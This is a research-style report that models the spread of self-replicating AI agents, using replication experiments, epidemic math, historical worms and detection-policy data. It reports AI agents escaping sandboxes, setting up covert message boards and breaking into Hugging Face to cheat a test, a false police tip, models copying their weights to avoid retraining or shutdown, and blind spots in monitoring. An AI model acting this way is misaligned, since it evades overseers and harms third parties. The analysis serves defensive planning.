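The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 can't be used in the same calculation, because Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than a copy of itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its own runs at the first hop and in 6% at the third. Using 81% would imply that a copy needs only 1.2 attempts to replace itself.

If an Opus agent made ten attempts, it would start about eight Qwen agents, and the population would then grow at Qwen's rate. If each Qwen agent also made ten attempts, it would start about two more at a 19% success rate but only 0.6 at 6%, and at 6% the population would die out. The Opus agent thus starts the outbreak with eight copies instead of one, which brings the deadline forward by three doubling times and makes the outbreak much less likely to end by chance.

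The 81% would be a rate per generation if Opus could start more agents like itself, for example because somebody had stolen and published its weights. The same would be true of an open-weight model with the same ability. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If the same gap applied to this task, open-weight models would have caught up with Opus 4.6 between June and October 2026. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests, which is some evidence for this, but those tests don't give a success rate against Palisade's targets. A more capable open-weight model may also need more GPUs, so fewer machines could run it.

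### Spread through a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues let a population of agents grow without choosing its targets for it. They built a network of 33 virtual machines, resembling those of a company, and released one agent into it with no information about the network. They ran this experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

On average, the agent and its successors gained control of 23.1 machines and started new agents on 20.4 of them. The longest lines of descent averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven at most. Individual attempts gained control of a machine 44% of the time, and 88% of those successes led to a new agent, so roughly 39% of attempts produced a new agent.

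This is close to the 33% in Palisade's test, but the generation time is very different. Five generations in seven days is about 1.4 days each, compared with 54 minutes. The agents had to explore the network and work out what was wrong with each machine, which took hundreds of model requests per target. They needed about five days to reach half of the network. Combining the success rate from one experiment with the generation time from the other could make a growth estimate wrong by a factor of nearly 40.

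The population also grew linearly at first, then more slowly as it ran out of easy targets. The branching process predicts exponential growth, so a doubling time fitted to these runs would be misleading. Growth was probably linear because the number of agents increased while the compute stayed fixed. To save GPUs, all 15 experiments ran the model on a shared pool of 30 chips outside the network, which could handle about ten simultaneous requests per experiment. Twenty agents therefore had little more computing capacity than five. In a real outbreak, a new copy with its own GPU would add capacity, while one without would have to share a GPU already in use.

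The shared pool also means that the 20.4 new agents were not independent copies. Each sent its requests back to the machine where the outbreak had started, so disconnecting that machine would have stopped them all. They still show how far control can spread, and the separate test with a 69% success rate supports the claim that some of them could have become independent.

All 33 machines had at least one security flaw and nobody tried to remove the agents, so the experiment provides no estimate of μ, the share of copies lost per attempt. The agents shared what they learned and took turns at difficult targets, but the experiment does not show how much they gained from this collaboration because the researchers did not compare populations of different sizes.

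The agents succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. Repairing old flaws might therefore slow a population of agents only until new ones are published and the supply of targets recovers.

### Estimating R and k from records

Investigators of a real outbreak could estimate R and k, which measures how unevenly cases spread, if they knew which copy had started which. No copying experiment has published data on enough generations to estimate R and k, but a September 2026 study of instructions spreading between agents has the kind of records needed.

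*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that never communicate directly but read each other's documents. An assistant that reads a document containing harmful instructions may remember them and add them to documents it writes later. The simulation starts no new copies of a model, so its results don't measure how fast copies would spread, though the same method would be used to measure that.

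The largest simulations put 30 agents in each of three communities and ran each community with four different models. In these 12 runs, 318 of the 360 agents adopted the instructions. Estimating R by dividing the number of transmissions by the number of affected agents always gives a result below 1, because each affected agent has only one source and the agents that start an outbreak have none among the others. Here, about 286 transmissions among 318 affected agents would give an R of 0.9, which would suggest that the outbreaks were dying out even though they had reached 88% of the agents.

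Agents affected late have little time to affect others, and few unaffected agents are left by then. The researchers therefore looked at the 103 agents affected in the first 15 time steps. These affected 1.66 others on average. For individual models the average ranged from 1.32 to 2.12, but these estimates are fragile. The highest, for Kimi-K2.6, comes from 25 agents, one of which affected 19 others. Without that agent it would be about 1.4.

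Rearranging the earlier formula for the variance gives k from the average number of transmissions per agent, m, and its variance, s²:

k = m²/(s² − m)

The researchers instead fitted the whole distribution, which makes better use of small samples, and found a k of 0.79 across all models. Of the affected agents, 53% affected no other agents, and the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. If all agents had been equally likely to pass the instructions on, each affecting 0.9 others on average, about 41% would still have affected none by chance. So there was some superspreading, but less than in SARS. The models differed greatly, with a k of 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and no superspreading for GPT-5.6 Luna.

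Agents affected late also distort k, because they add zeros unrelated to the agents themselves. Among agents affected in the first 30 steps, 43% affected nobody, compared with 53% of all agents, so the true k is probably above 0.79.

We can check these estimates against the number of outbreaks that failed. With an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, an outbreak should die out 64% of the time if it starts from one agent and 26% of the time if it starts from three. Each run started with three altered documents, so about three of the 12 runs should have failed, but none did. This is probably because the researchers designed the communities so that outbreaks would not die out too easily. R and k depend on the network as well as the agents, so these estimates may not apply to another network.

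The median time between an agent adopting the instructions and transmitting them to others was ten time steps. A step has no fixed length in hours, so this can't be converted into a growth rate. Palisade's copying tests recorded times in hours but covered only a few generations.

Some chains of transmission ended only because the simulation did. In smaller communities, this was true of 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers corrected for it by estimating the chance that a chain continues as

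further hops/(further hops + chains that stopped by themselves)

This gave 98% per hop for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Palisade's timed chain, which the researchers ended after three hops, the formula gives 2/(2 + 0), or 100%. A single chain that was ended before it failed can't support that estimate. Researchers should let such chains run until they stop on their own, and publish the failures.

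The study also separates two parts of R that copying tests do not distinguish. The first is how often an unaffected agent encounters an altered document when it reads something (18% to 55%, depending on the model). The second is how often it adopts the instructions once it has read them (69% to 100%). Encounters limited the spread more than adoption did, so making agents more resistant would have helped less than keeping altered documents out of circulation. Palisade measured only the equivalent of the second part, since its agents encountered a suitable target every time.

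The records also contain evidence that documents acted as a reservoir. One document directly affected 14 agents over 41 time steps, and in another run a line of transmission stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. Resetting the affected agents would not have ended these outbreaks, because the documents would have remained.

Two features of the experiment limit its use even for instructions. In the main runs, an outside service restored the instructions to their full wording whenever an agent passed them on. In a test without this service, which used a different model, only 21% of agents fully adopted the instructions. The researchers also inferred which agents had affected which others from the order in which agents read documents. They could check 24 of these links against the content of the documents, and 23 were consistent with it. Investigators of a real outbreak would probably have less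 complete records.

### Whether models try to copy themselves

In all the copying experiments described so far, researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The results apply directly to a spreading agent that people release deliberately, because its instructions can travel with it, as they did in Palisade's chain. For spread that an agent starts on its own initiative, we also need to know how often agents try to copy themselves.

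Some models have tried to replicate under particular conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. It also cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in which Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without this training, the rate was 0.5%. The Fudan team also reports cases in which a model working on another task noticed that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

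AISI, by contrast, had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. The results are compatible, because the other researchers created situations in which copying was natural. A forecast depends on how often such situations arise in ordinary use, which these experiments can't measure. Tests that find no attempts also can't rule out rare ones. If 10,000 test runs produced no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 attempts in ten million real sessions.

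A low rate of attempts to spread mainly reduces the number of outbreaks that start. It may do little to slow an outbreak that has started, because the copies have the same weights and instructions as the agent that chose to spread, and will probably make the same choice. The number of attempts per copy could therefore be high during an outbreak even if almost no agents try to spread.

### Measured and unmeasured parameters

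AI companies may now have less reason to close the remaining gaps. According to Palisade, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes autonomous replication among the thresholds for its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not affect releases.

In the table, "measured" means that several experiments have produced a number under laboratory conditions. That number may be different in other conditions.

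| Parameter | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of setting up a copy on an accessible machine | Measured | About 70% for the best 2025 systems and in the Toronto test |
| Ability of a copy to make another | Measured | Three hops in one chain, with lower success rates at later hops |
| Chance that a whole attempt succeeds (q) | Partly measured | 0–33% for open-weight models against weak, known targets |
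| Generation time | Partly measured | From 54 minutes to about 1.4 days, depending on the experiment |
| How often agents try to spread | Partly measured | Frequent in some constructed situations, unknown in ordinary use |
| Gains from collaboration (β) | Partly measured | Security tasks with up to 16 agents, but no copying tasks |
| Income per copy | Partly measured | A few examples, mostly too low to pay for growth |
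| Variation between copies (k) | Not measured | Available only for spreading instructions |
| New copies per success (κ) | Not measured | Copying tests allowed one new copy per success |
| Number of suitable machines | Not measured | Only rough totals of chips shipped |
| Share of copies lost (μ) | Not measured | Nobody removed copies during the tests |
| R and growth rate outside the laboratory | Not measured | Both depend on the three rows above |
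| Detection delay, response delay and removal capacity (C) | Not measured | The tests included no responders |

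## What do worms, botnets and recent incidents show about detection and removal?

No laboratory test of AI agents copying themselves has included anyone trying to stop them. But network engineers have fought computer worms for decades, and in 2026 two AI companies had to investigate what their own agents had done on other people's systems. These cases give rough values for detection delay, response delay and how much a clean-up misses. None involved a spreading AI agent, so the values need adjusting before anyone uses them in an estimate.

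### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted over 2,000 new infections a minute at the outbreak's peak (*Code-Red*, 2002). Early on, the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate one infected machine would become 359,000 in a little over 11 hours, so exponential growth describes most of the outbreak fairly well.

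The worm stopped spreading on the 20th of the month because it was programmed to, not because responders stopped it. It started spreading again on 1 August.

Slammer spread much faster. In January 2003 the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 machines. At the initial doubling rate, that would have taken about two and a half minutes, but the copies soon filled the network connections they needed to spread. Each new copy then added less to the spread than the one before, as in the Toronto experiment, where agents shared a fixed pool of GPUs.

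The time to intervene against Slammer ran out before anyone could have read an alert. Network operators blocked its traffic within hours, which was easy because the worm used one channel that few people needed. An agent that communicates through ordinary web traffic would be harder to block this way.

Microsoft had released patches for both flaws, one month before Code Red and six months before Slammer. Hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable, so knowing that a patch exists is little help in estimating how many targets remain.

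An agent that has to copy its own model weights would spread more slowly than the Slammer worm. Slammer was only 404 bytes, whereas the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, like the one in Palisade's chain, take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a fast one-gigabit-per-second office connection takes about seven minutes, and the receiving machine also needs a suitable GPU. Code Red is a closer comparison. Its doubling time was about 40 minutes, compared with the two hours implied by Palisade's laboratory results, though the two-hour figure depends on an easy target always being available.

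The worms were easier to contain in one respect. Each exploited a single flaw in one product, so fixing that flaw on a machine protected it from the worm permanently. An agent that fails to break into a machine one way can try another.

### Two ways to block a worm

How quickly would defenders have had to react to Code Red? *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a similar worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines. The aim was to keep infections below 1% of them for 24 hours, and the study compared two methods:

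- Blacklisting blocks traffic from machines that defenders know to be infected. It had to start within 20 minutes of each infection.
- Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. It had to start within about two hours of the outbreak.

Blacklisting has the tighter time limit because the delay starts again with each newly infected machine. In the simulation, an infected machine at first found a new victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders took longer than that to block it, it would infect more than one other machine on average, and R would be above 1. The same calculation gives a limit of about 12 seconds for Slammer and the 2.7 hours given earlier for the agents in Palisade's chain.

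With content filtering, defenders face the delay only once, because every copy of the worm carries the same code. The equivalent for an agent would be anything all its copies share, such as a stolen key, a wallet or a recognisable pattern of requests. This advantage could be short-lived, because copies that can rewrite their own software might stop sharing the feature defenders use to recognise them.

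Both limits assume that defences cover the whole internet. Under more realistic assumptions, Moore and colleagues concluded that defences would have to cover nearly all internet paths. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the number of computers infected by a worm doubles every 37 minutes without filters. If filters block 90% of the worm's attempts to spread, the number doubles about every six hours, which is still a 15-fold increase in a day. If they block only half, it doubles every 74 minutes, or about 19 times a day.

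Gaps in coverage could matter more for an agent than for a worm. Code Red tried addresses at random and wasted most of its attempts on protected networks, while an agent could notice which providers cooperate with responders and rent from the others. But far fewer companies rent out large numbers of GPUs than run networks, so getting nearly all of them to cooperate may be feasible, at least for models that need data-centre chips.

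### What remains after a takedown

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. The infected machines checked long lists of web addresses for instructions, so in early 2009 security companies and internet registries formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the criminals could use them. Although a later version of the worm generated 50,000 new addresses a day, the effort worked and the criminals lost control of the machines.

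However, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million of the machines were still infected six years later, although the criminals had long since abandoned them. National centres that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

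Owners had little reason to act, because an infected computer usually worked normally. The worm could also reinfect a cleaned machine that still had the flaw. According to the study, the remaining users were largely out of reach, so the share of infections removed each month probably falls over time as the easy cases go first. If so, an estimate extrapolated from the first month of a clean-up would be too optimistic about eradication.

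A running agent would probably not go unnoticed for as long as Conficker did, because it occupies a GPU that somebody wants to use or runs up a bill that somebody has to pay. But a stored file of weights uses almost none of its host's resources, so Conficker is better evidence of how long a reservoir of such files would last.

Police were in a better position against Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented to one another. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers and used them to send the infected machines an update that removed the malicious software on 25 April. Emotet returned that November, after its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, a separate network of hijacked machines that the police operation had left running.

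The police removed far more copies than any team could have by visiting machines one by one, but the spread restarted ten months later because people who had the software were still free. If an agent's weights were published, its spread could restart without the original operators.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on detection delay. Its *M-Trends 2025*, which covers investigations from 2024, gives a median of 11 days before an intruder was discovered. The median was 10 days when victims noticed the intrusion themselves and 26 days when an outside party, such as the police, told them. Victims learned of the intrusion from someone else in 57% of cases, including 14% in which the attackers announced it, usually with a ransom demand.

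These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered and paid Mandiant to investigate, so the true delays are probably longer. They also describe single intrusions, whereas a population of copies gives defenders many chances to notice at least one copy.

Suppose every copy sits in a different company, and each company has a constant daily chance of noticing its copy, with a median detection time of 11 days. If the population doubles every two days, some company will probably have noticed a copy by about day 4.5, when there are about five. But that company would see an ordinary break-in. To detect the spread, somebody would have to recognise that the break-in is part of a growing population, which may mean comparing evidence with other victims.

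Cloud providers can be much quicker when they know what to look for. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately published Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Amazon restricted the keys within two minutes. Criminals who wanted to mine cryptocurrency were also watching the site and took about five minutes to find and use new keys.

This is close to a best case, because Amazon searches public code for its own keys and so knew about the leak before any abuse began. Such a search would not find a key that someone stole privately, so the provider would have to notice unusual activity or wait for the customer to complain. There is less public data on accounts that criminals hijack to run AI models. Sysdig, another security company, estimated in 2024 that such abuse could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. A customer with a spending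 alert would notice that within hours, but one who waits for the monthly bill might not notice for weeks.

Detecting a stolen cloud account could therefore plausibly take from minutes to about a month. If an agent rents servers with its own money, there is no victim to report it, so none of these figures apply.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case involving AI agents is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, they were mainly looking for clues about how to cheat on the test.

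OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for each stage:

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent posts the first message |
| 26 May | 14 | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | 46 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | 54 | Staff find that agents have taken over the service, and rebuild it |
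| 8 July | 57 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | 60 | Agents first obtain data from inside Hugging Face |
| 13 July | 62 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | 68 | Another monitoring alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 29 July | 78 | OpenAI shuts down the last model of the family involved |

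METR focused on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of what happened before or after, so the dates for the earlier warnings and the clean-up are based on that account.

The detection delay depends on what counts as the start. The alert that led OpenAI to act came 68 days after the first message, but 11.5 days after agents reached the internet for the second time. The latter is close to Mandiant's median. Hugging Face was faster, cutting off the agents about two and a half days after they first obtained its data, and most of that time was a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system sorting the company's security alerts spotted the attack, and that the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

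That change may be more important than it seems. The three alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also all came on weekends.

The 27 June alert is the most instructive failure because the technical side of detection worked. Responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The delay would be 22 days shorter if it were measured to the first alert instead of the one that led to action, so an estimate based on how quickly monitoring tools raise alerts can be far too optimistic.

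The first clean-up didn't last either. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, withdrew the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early the next day. It resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild and had a new message board within 63 hours. Part of the reason is that OpenAI had trained the model while the old board was in use, so new agents were already inclined to look for something similar, and rebuilding the service did not remove that inclination.

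There was a further setback on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found files the earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. These files are a small example of a reservoir, although they preserved a means of access rather than a copy of an agent.

#### How long it took to stop

OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and one created a new administrator account. If the agents had been copying themselves at the rate implied by Palisade's laboratory results, their number would have grown almost eightfold over the same period.

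In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. These totals suggest that removing what agents leave behind can be a larger job than stopping the agents. They don't measure how many copies of an agent responders can remove, because none of the items was a copy.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the explanation, but they didn't put the parts together until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off the attackers. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a worried customer. They made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

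OpenAI reported that all work involving the model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Finding every version took ten days from the alert, even though they were all on the company's own computers.

#### Why this was not an outbreak

OpenAI's tests started the agents and supplied all of their compute, so the agents were not a self-sustaining population of copies. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but that code carried out instructions from agents still running at OpenAI, so the servers held no copies by the definition used here. Many of the test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the message board fell sharply even though no responder had acted.

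Participation in the main message board spread quickly at first, with more than 50 agents finding it within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. If "a few" means four, the number of participants doubled about every 43 minutes, close to Code Red's rate. Growing from 50 to the final total of about 1,200 took roughly five more days, or more than a day per doubling, and much of that growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Extrapolating from the first evening would have predicted far too many participants, because the supply of agents depended on OpenAI's schedule.

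METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack. Wu and colleagues, who treat the incident as an epidemic of behaviour, caution that it is still unclear how so many agents came to use the same board. The agents may have passed its location to one another or found it independently. Only passing it on would count as transmission, so the participation figures can't be used to calculate R.

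The detection delay is probably the number from this case that applies best to other cases. OpenAI has more expertise in AI agents than almost any other organisation, and it still needed 11.5 days to detect the problem, even counting from the most favourable starting point. It acted five and a half hours later, by which time an outbreak that started from one copy and doubled every two days would have reached about 58 copies. A team that could remove 50 copies a day could still have contained it, while a team that could remove 20 a day would have been at its limit. With a delay of 68 days, no team could have contained it.

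The response delay is less applicable to agents running on strangers' machines, where five and a half hours would be a very optimistic assumption. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own tests, without a warrant or anyone else's permission.

### Actions that nobody noticed

On 18 July, the day before the alert that led OpenAI to act, a much smaller incident went unnoticed. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the agent submitted a false tip there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

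Anthropic also took more than two months to discover the incident, according to a report relayed in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026).

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, agents ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or accessed data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. These cases didn't involve a population of copies either, and the false tip required no removal.

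A single harmless form gives people little to notice, so the 81 days are a poor guide to how long a spreading agent would go unnoticed. They are more relevant to the first copy in an outbreak, which may also do nothing that anyone would complain about. If an outbreak doubled every two days, it could pass any realistic removal limit in the first three weeks.

More serious cases had also gone unnoticed. In four incidents during hacking tests, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. SecurityBrief US reports that the first incidents to come to light affected three organisations, and that neither of the two Anthropic had reached had detected anything.

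Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for such cases. The first scan covered about 141,000 records of agents' work and found three, but missed the January incident mentioned earlier, which came to light in August while staff were gathering files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

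This is reassuring about how rare such incidents were, but less so about how reliably the search finds them. It found all four known cases, but a method that misses up to about half of all such incidents could have done the same.

A company that knows about an incident may not tell others who could respond, which delays their detection of it. OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and a reconstruction cited by Wu and colleagues found about 18,000 posts there. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

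In most of these cases, the company running the agents eventually discovered the incident from its own records. Anthropic could search 481 million records because its models run on systems it controls. A copy running from downloaded weights on a stranger's server would leave the developer no such records, so cloud providers or victims would have to discover it. Hugging Face noticed within days, but the Philadelphia police and the two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

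## How does monitoring shift the window?

Every extra copy gives someone another chance to spot a strange bill or a slow machine, so an outbreak is likely to be noticed sooner when more copies are running. The earlier examples left this out and assumed that somebody noticed on day 10 regardless of the number of copies. Better monitoring makes each copy easier to notice, so responders find out while fewer copies are running.

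### How many copies are running at first detection?

Let δ be the chance per day that somebody notices a particular copy and recognises it as part of a spreading population. With N copies, the chance of detection is δN per day. A large population is more visible, but it also passes through each size more quickly, since growing by one copy takes only 1/(rN) days. Multiplying the two gives

chance of detection per added copy = δN × 1/(rN) = δ/r

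The N cancels, so every added copy brings the same chance of detection. The population therefore has about 1 + r/δ copies on average when somebody first detects it, and the number above one follows an exponential distribution:

chance of passing N copies unnoticed = e^(−(δ/r)(N − 1))

With a doubling time of two days, the growth rate r is 0.347 per day. If people notice 1% of copies per day, the average size at detection is about 36 copies. If they notice 0.2% per day, it is about 174. At 1% per day, people would find a quarter of outbreaks by the time they reached 11 copies, but one in ten would pass 80 before anyone noticed.

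The average is the same if copies start others at random times. *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (Trapman and Bootsma, 2008) showed that the number of infectious people at first detection follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential, regardless of how long people stay infectious. For a given growth rate, losing copies also has little effect on the average, which is still about 36 if copies disappear at random and R is 2.5.

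A geometric distribution has only one parameter, so responders can't estimate both r and δ from the number of copies at detection alone. Finding 36 copies could mean the population doubles every two days and people notice 1% of copies per day, or that it doubles every 20 days and they notice 0.1%. The first case is an emergency, while the second leaves weeks to respond. Trapman and Bootsma suggest tracing the outbreak back to its first case to find out how long it has been spreading. In the hospital outbreaks described in *Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016), staff test everyone after the first detection, and patients' admission dates provide the missing information. For agents, responders would need a record of when each copy started, so they should save those records before they shut anything down.

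The records may still exaggerate the growth rate. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, point out that outbreaks that survive usually happened to grow quickly at first. At the beginning, their transmission rate is the normal rate multiplied by one plus the chance of extinction. With an R of 2.5 and constant rates, that chance is 40%, so the first copy of the agent would start others at 1.4 times the usual rate.

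### From a deadline to a probability

Suppose again that a team can remove 50 copies a day, so the threshold is 144 copies, and that the team needs two days to start. The population doubles in that time, so somebody has to detect it before it reaches 72 copies. The chance of this is 87% if people notice 1% of copies per day, but only 34% if they notice 0.2%.

| Copies noticed per day | Median number at detection | Contained if removal starts at once | After two days | After four days |
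|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 121 | 56% | 34% | 18% |
| 1% | 25 | 98% | 87% | 64% |
| 5% | 6 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

For this team, 144 copies is still a fixed limit. But the team can't know in advance how many copies will be running when it starts work, so it can only estimate its chance of being in time. That chance falls gradually while the outbreak goes unnoticed. At 1% per day, it starts at 87%, drops to 65% at 36 copies and 30% at 60, and reaches zero at 72. The two-day response delay makes 72 copies the point of no return, because detection after that comes too late.

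If D is the response delay, the chance of containment is

1 − e^(−(δ/r)(N* × e^(−rD) − 1))

In this example, doubling δ, doubling the removal capacity and starting two days sooner would each raise the chance from 87% to about 98%. Growth has a larger effect, since the chance would drop to 22% if the population doubled every day instead of every two days.

Planners can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how much detection they need. Czuppon and colleagues ask a similar question about disease: how many people would health services have to test each day to find clusters of infection before they exceed a given size? The team here would need people to notice about 1.5% of copies per day to have a 95% chance of success, or about 3% if the team took four days to start.

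For comparison, Mandiant's median of 11 days to discover an intruder corresponds to a δ of about 6%. That δ is probably too optimistic, because recognising a spreading population takes longer than noticing a break-in.

Uncertainty about δ also lowers the chance of containment. If δ is equally likely to be 1% or 0.2%, the chance is the average of 87% and 34%, or about 60%. If δ were known to be 0.6%, the average of the two values, the chance would be 71%.

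### What each kind of monitoring can see

Monitoring at different points changes different parameters, and every point has blind spots.

| Who or what does the monitoring | What it mainly changes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI developer | δ and removal capacity for copies that use its service | Copies running from weights on other computers |
| Cloud providers | δ, response delay and removal capacity for rented machines | Hijacked devices, private hardware and other providers' customers |
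| Payment and identity checks | Growth rate of copies that pay rent, and links between accounts | Copies that pay for nothing |
| Network monitoring | δ, including for hijacked machines | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Chip tracking | Available compute, and the time needed to find hardware | What a chip is running, and any chip outside the scheme |

A developer can read what copies do through its own service and cut them off at once, but it can't see what copies running from downloaded weights do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports Palisade experiments in which some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Hugging Face could have recorded those downloads, but they would have looked like thousands of legitimate ones.

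Cloud providers can see how much computing power each customer uses, when the account was opened and who pays for it, and they can close accounts. But each provider sees only its own customers, so if an agent's copies are spread over ten providers, each may see only a small, unremarkable account.

Network monitoring is the only method in the table that might detect a copy on a hijacked household device whose owner pays no attention. It works best when copies have to contact a known address or move large files. It works much less well against copies that run by themselves and produce little unusual-looking traffic.

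The average δ can hide these blind spots. Suppose half of the copies run on rented servers, where providers notice 2% of them per day, and the other half run where nobody is looking. The average is 1% per day, so providers still detect the first copy when there are about 36. But about 18 of those are on unmonitored machines and will keep multiplying after responders remove the rest, so eradication depends on finding the copies that are monitored least.

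### Identity checks for renting compute

Checking who is renting a machine can slow the agent's growth as well as help detect it. In the earlier example of copies that pay rent, each copy needed $252 to start another, and the population doubled every 12.5 days. If identity checks caused so many failed applications that starting a copy cost $504, the population would double every 25 days, even if the checks never identified a copy.

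The main US proposal for identity checks on cloud customers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but not their American ones. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy of the proposal from March 2025, lists it as not enacted.

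A different rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

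The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop these companies from getting around limits on chip exports. It may lead data centres to learn more about their largest customers, but it would rarely help them notice a spreading agent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, so an outbreak of 144 copies with one H100 each would use less than a fifth of the threshold, even if every copy were in the same data centre. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

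Rules on payments are also unsettled. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes US regulators' attempts to apply identity checks to stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to the dollar or another asset. The coins can pass through several wallets before anyone exchanges them for dollars, so a check at the exchange may come long after an agent has used them to pay for servers.

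In November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on more cross-border payments and extend the collection requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed changing how often banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts. Neither proposal was designed with AI agents in mind.

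### Tracking chips

If every advanced chip reported its location, responders could find hardware more quickly and governments would know roughly how much compute an agent might obtain. But they couldn't tell from a chip's location what it is running, so tracking would do little to shorten the detection delay.

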